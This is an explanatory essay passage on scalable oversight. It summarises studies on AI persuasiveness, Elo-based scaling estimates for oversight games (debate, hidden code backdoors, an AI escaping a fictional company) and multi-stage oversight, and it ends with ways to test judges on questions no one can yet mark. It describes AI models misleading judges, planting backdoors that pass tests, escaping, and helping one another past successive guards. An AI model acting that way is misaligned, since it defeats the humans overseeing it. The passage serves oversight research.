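AI has since become more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't measure whether people's judgements become more accurate. A donation is neither correct nor incorrect, and a persuasive AI could also correct people's mistakes.

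The more persuasive an AI is, the weaker the evidence that it is right when it convinces someone. Suppose an AI is right about 75% of the questions a judge asks it. If it convinces her of 95% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, then about 88% of the answers that convince her are right. If it becomes skilled enough to convince her of 90% of its wrong answers, that figure falls to 76%, barely above the 75% she would expect from its record alone.

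### How success falls as the gap grows

Khan and colleagues also found that more capable AI judges were better at recognising the right answer, but they compared only a few models as judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap between overseer and AI widens. They had language models play games in which a *guard* tries to catch or stop an opponent, and they gave each model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the guard's chance of winning is

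1 / (1 + 10ᵈ)

where d is the opponent's rating minus the guard's, divided by 400. With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. A guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play it, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and finally levels off when more ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The line is steeper for some games than others, so a 400-point gap in general ability may mean a larger or smaller gap in playing strength.

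| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

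At this gap, a judge who hears the debate is right less than two percentage points more often than one who tosses a coin. Debate looks far better than the other games because a coin toss would already be right half the time.

#### Oversight in stages

The estimates already allow for a plan in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. An invented game shows when this helps. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If people use one stage to check a model 400 points more able than the one they trust, its extra ability cancels out the guard's advantage. With two stages, each guard faces an opponent only 200 points more able, so it keeps a 200-point lead.

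| Stages | Guard's lead at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Using more stages makes each step smaller and easier, but a single failure ruins the plan, and here the best number of stages is two. If guards had no advantage over equally able opponents, one stage would be best and would succeed only 9% of the time. The calculation treats the stages as independent, so the real chance of success would be lower if a model that got past its guard then helped the next one do the same.

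#### What the estimates rest on

In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from greater ability than guards did, because stronger models more often produced a program that passed its original tests and still failed on the input they had chosen. Among the hidden faults that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to spot. The result may therefore be less worrying for people who review AI-written programs than it seems. The opponents' advantage may also stop growing, because their success rate at producing such programs can't exceed 100%.

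More able judges did better in Debate, and more able debaters were no better at misleading them. This supports the hope that a judge needn't be as able as the debaters. But Recchia and colleagues note that the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. A fairer test would give better judges harder questions.

All the players were language models, and the estimates extend the fitted lines by assuming that no skill levels off. Three of the games also measure how well a model detects an opponent, played by a model instructed to take that role, rather than how well it checks claims. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about how often people would catch a real AI's false claims. The finding that success depends heavily on the task, and usually falls as the gap grows, is more likely to hold in general.

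### Questions that nobody can mark

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, notes that the tasks that need scalable oversight are by definition ones people struggle to evaluate. Sandwiching experiments avoid this problem by using questions that are too hard for the judges but not for experts. Anyone applying the results to claims beyond all human expertise has to argue that a specialist facing a superhuman AI is in much the same position as a layperson facing a model that knows some law.

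There are reasons to doubt this. The answer to a layperson's question about contract law is in books that the AI has probably read and that a diligent judge could find. If an AI discovers something new, the judge may have nothing to look up. Khan and colleagues make a related point about models whose knowledge comes from training and who can't easily cite a source for it. The experiments also gave judges a short list of answers, one of which was correct. A specialist reading an AI's new theory doesn't know whether the right answer is among those she is considering, or whether the question makes sense.

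Negative results carry over to harder questions more easily than positive ones, because if a method fails for laypeople on questions that specialists can answer, there is little reason to expect it to work on harder ones. A method that succeeded on many subjects, with judges at several levels of knowledge, would deserve more trust if its accuracy held steady as the gap in knowledge between judge and AI widened. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether extra time helps or harms judges who start with the wrong belief, since in their experiment more research made people surer of the AI's mistakes.

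Researchers could also give judges hard questions that will soon have answers, as auditors can with a drug trial whose results are unpublished. For example, mathematicians could use AI help to judge some of the proofs that OpenAI released without certificates, and record their verdicts before anyone formalises the proofs. If Lean later accepted a faithful translation of a proof, or someone found a fatal error, the researchers would learn whether the verdict was right.
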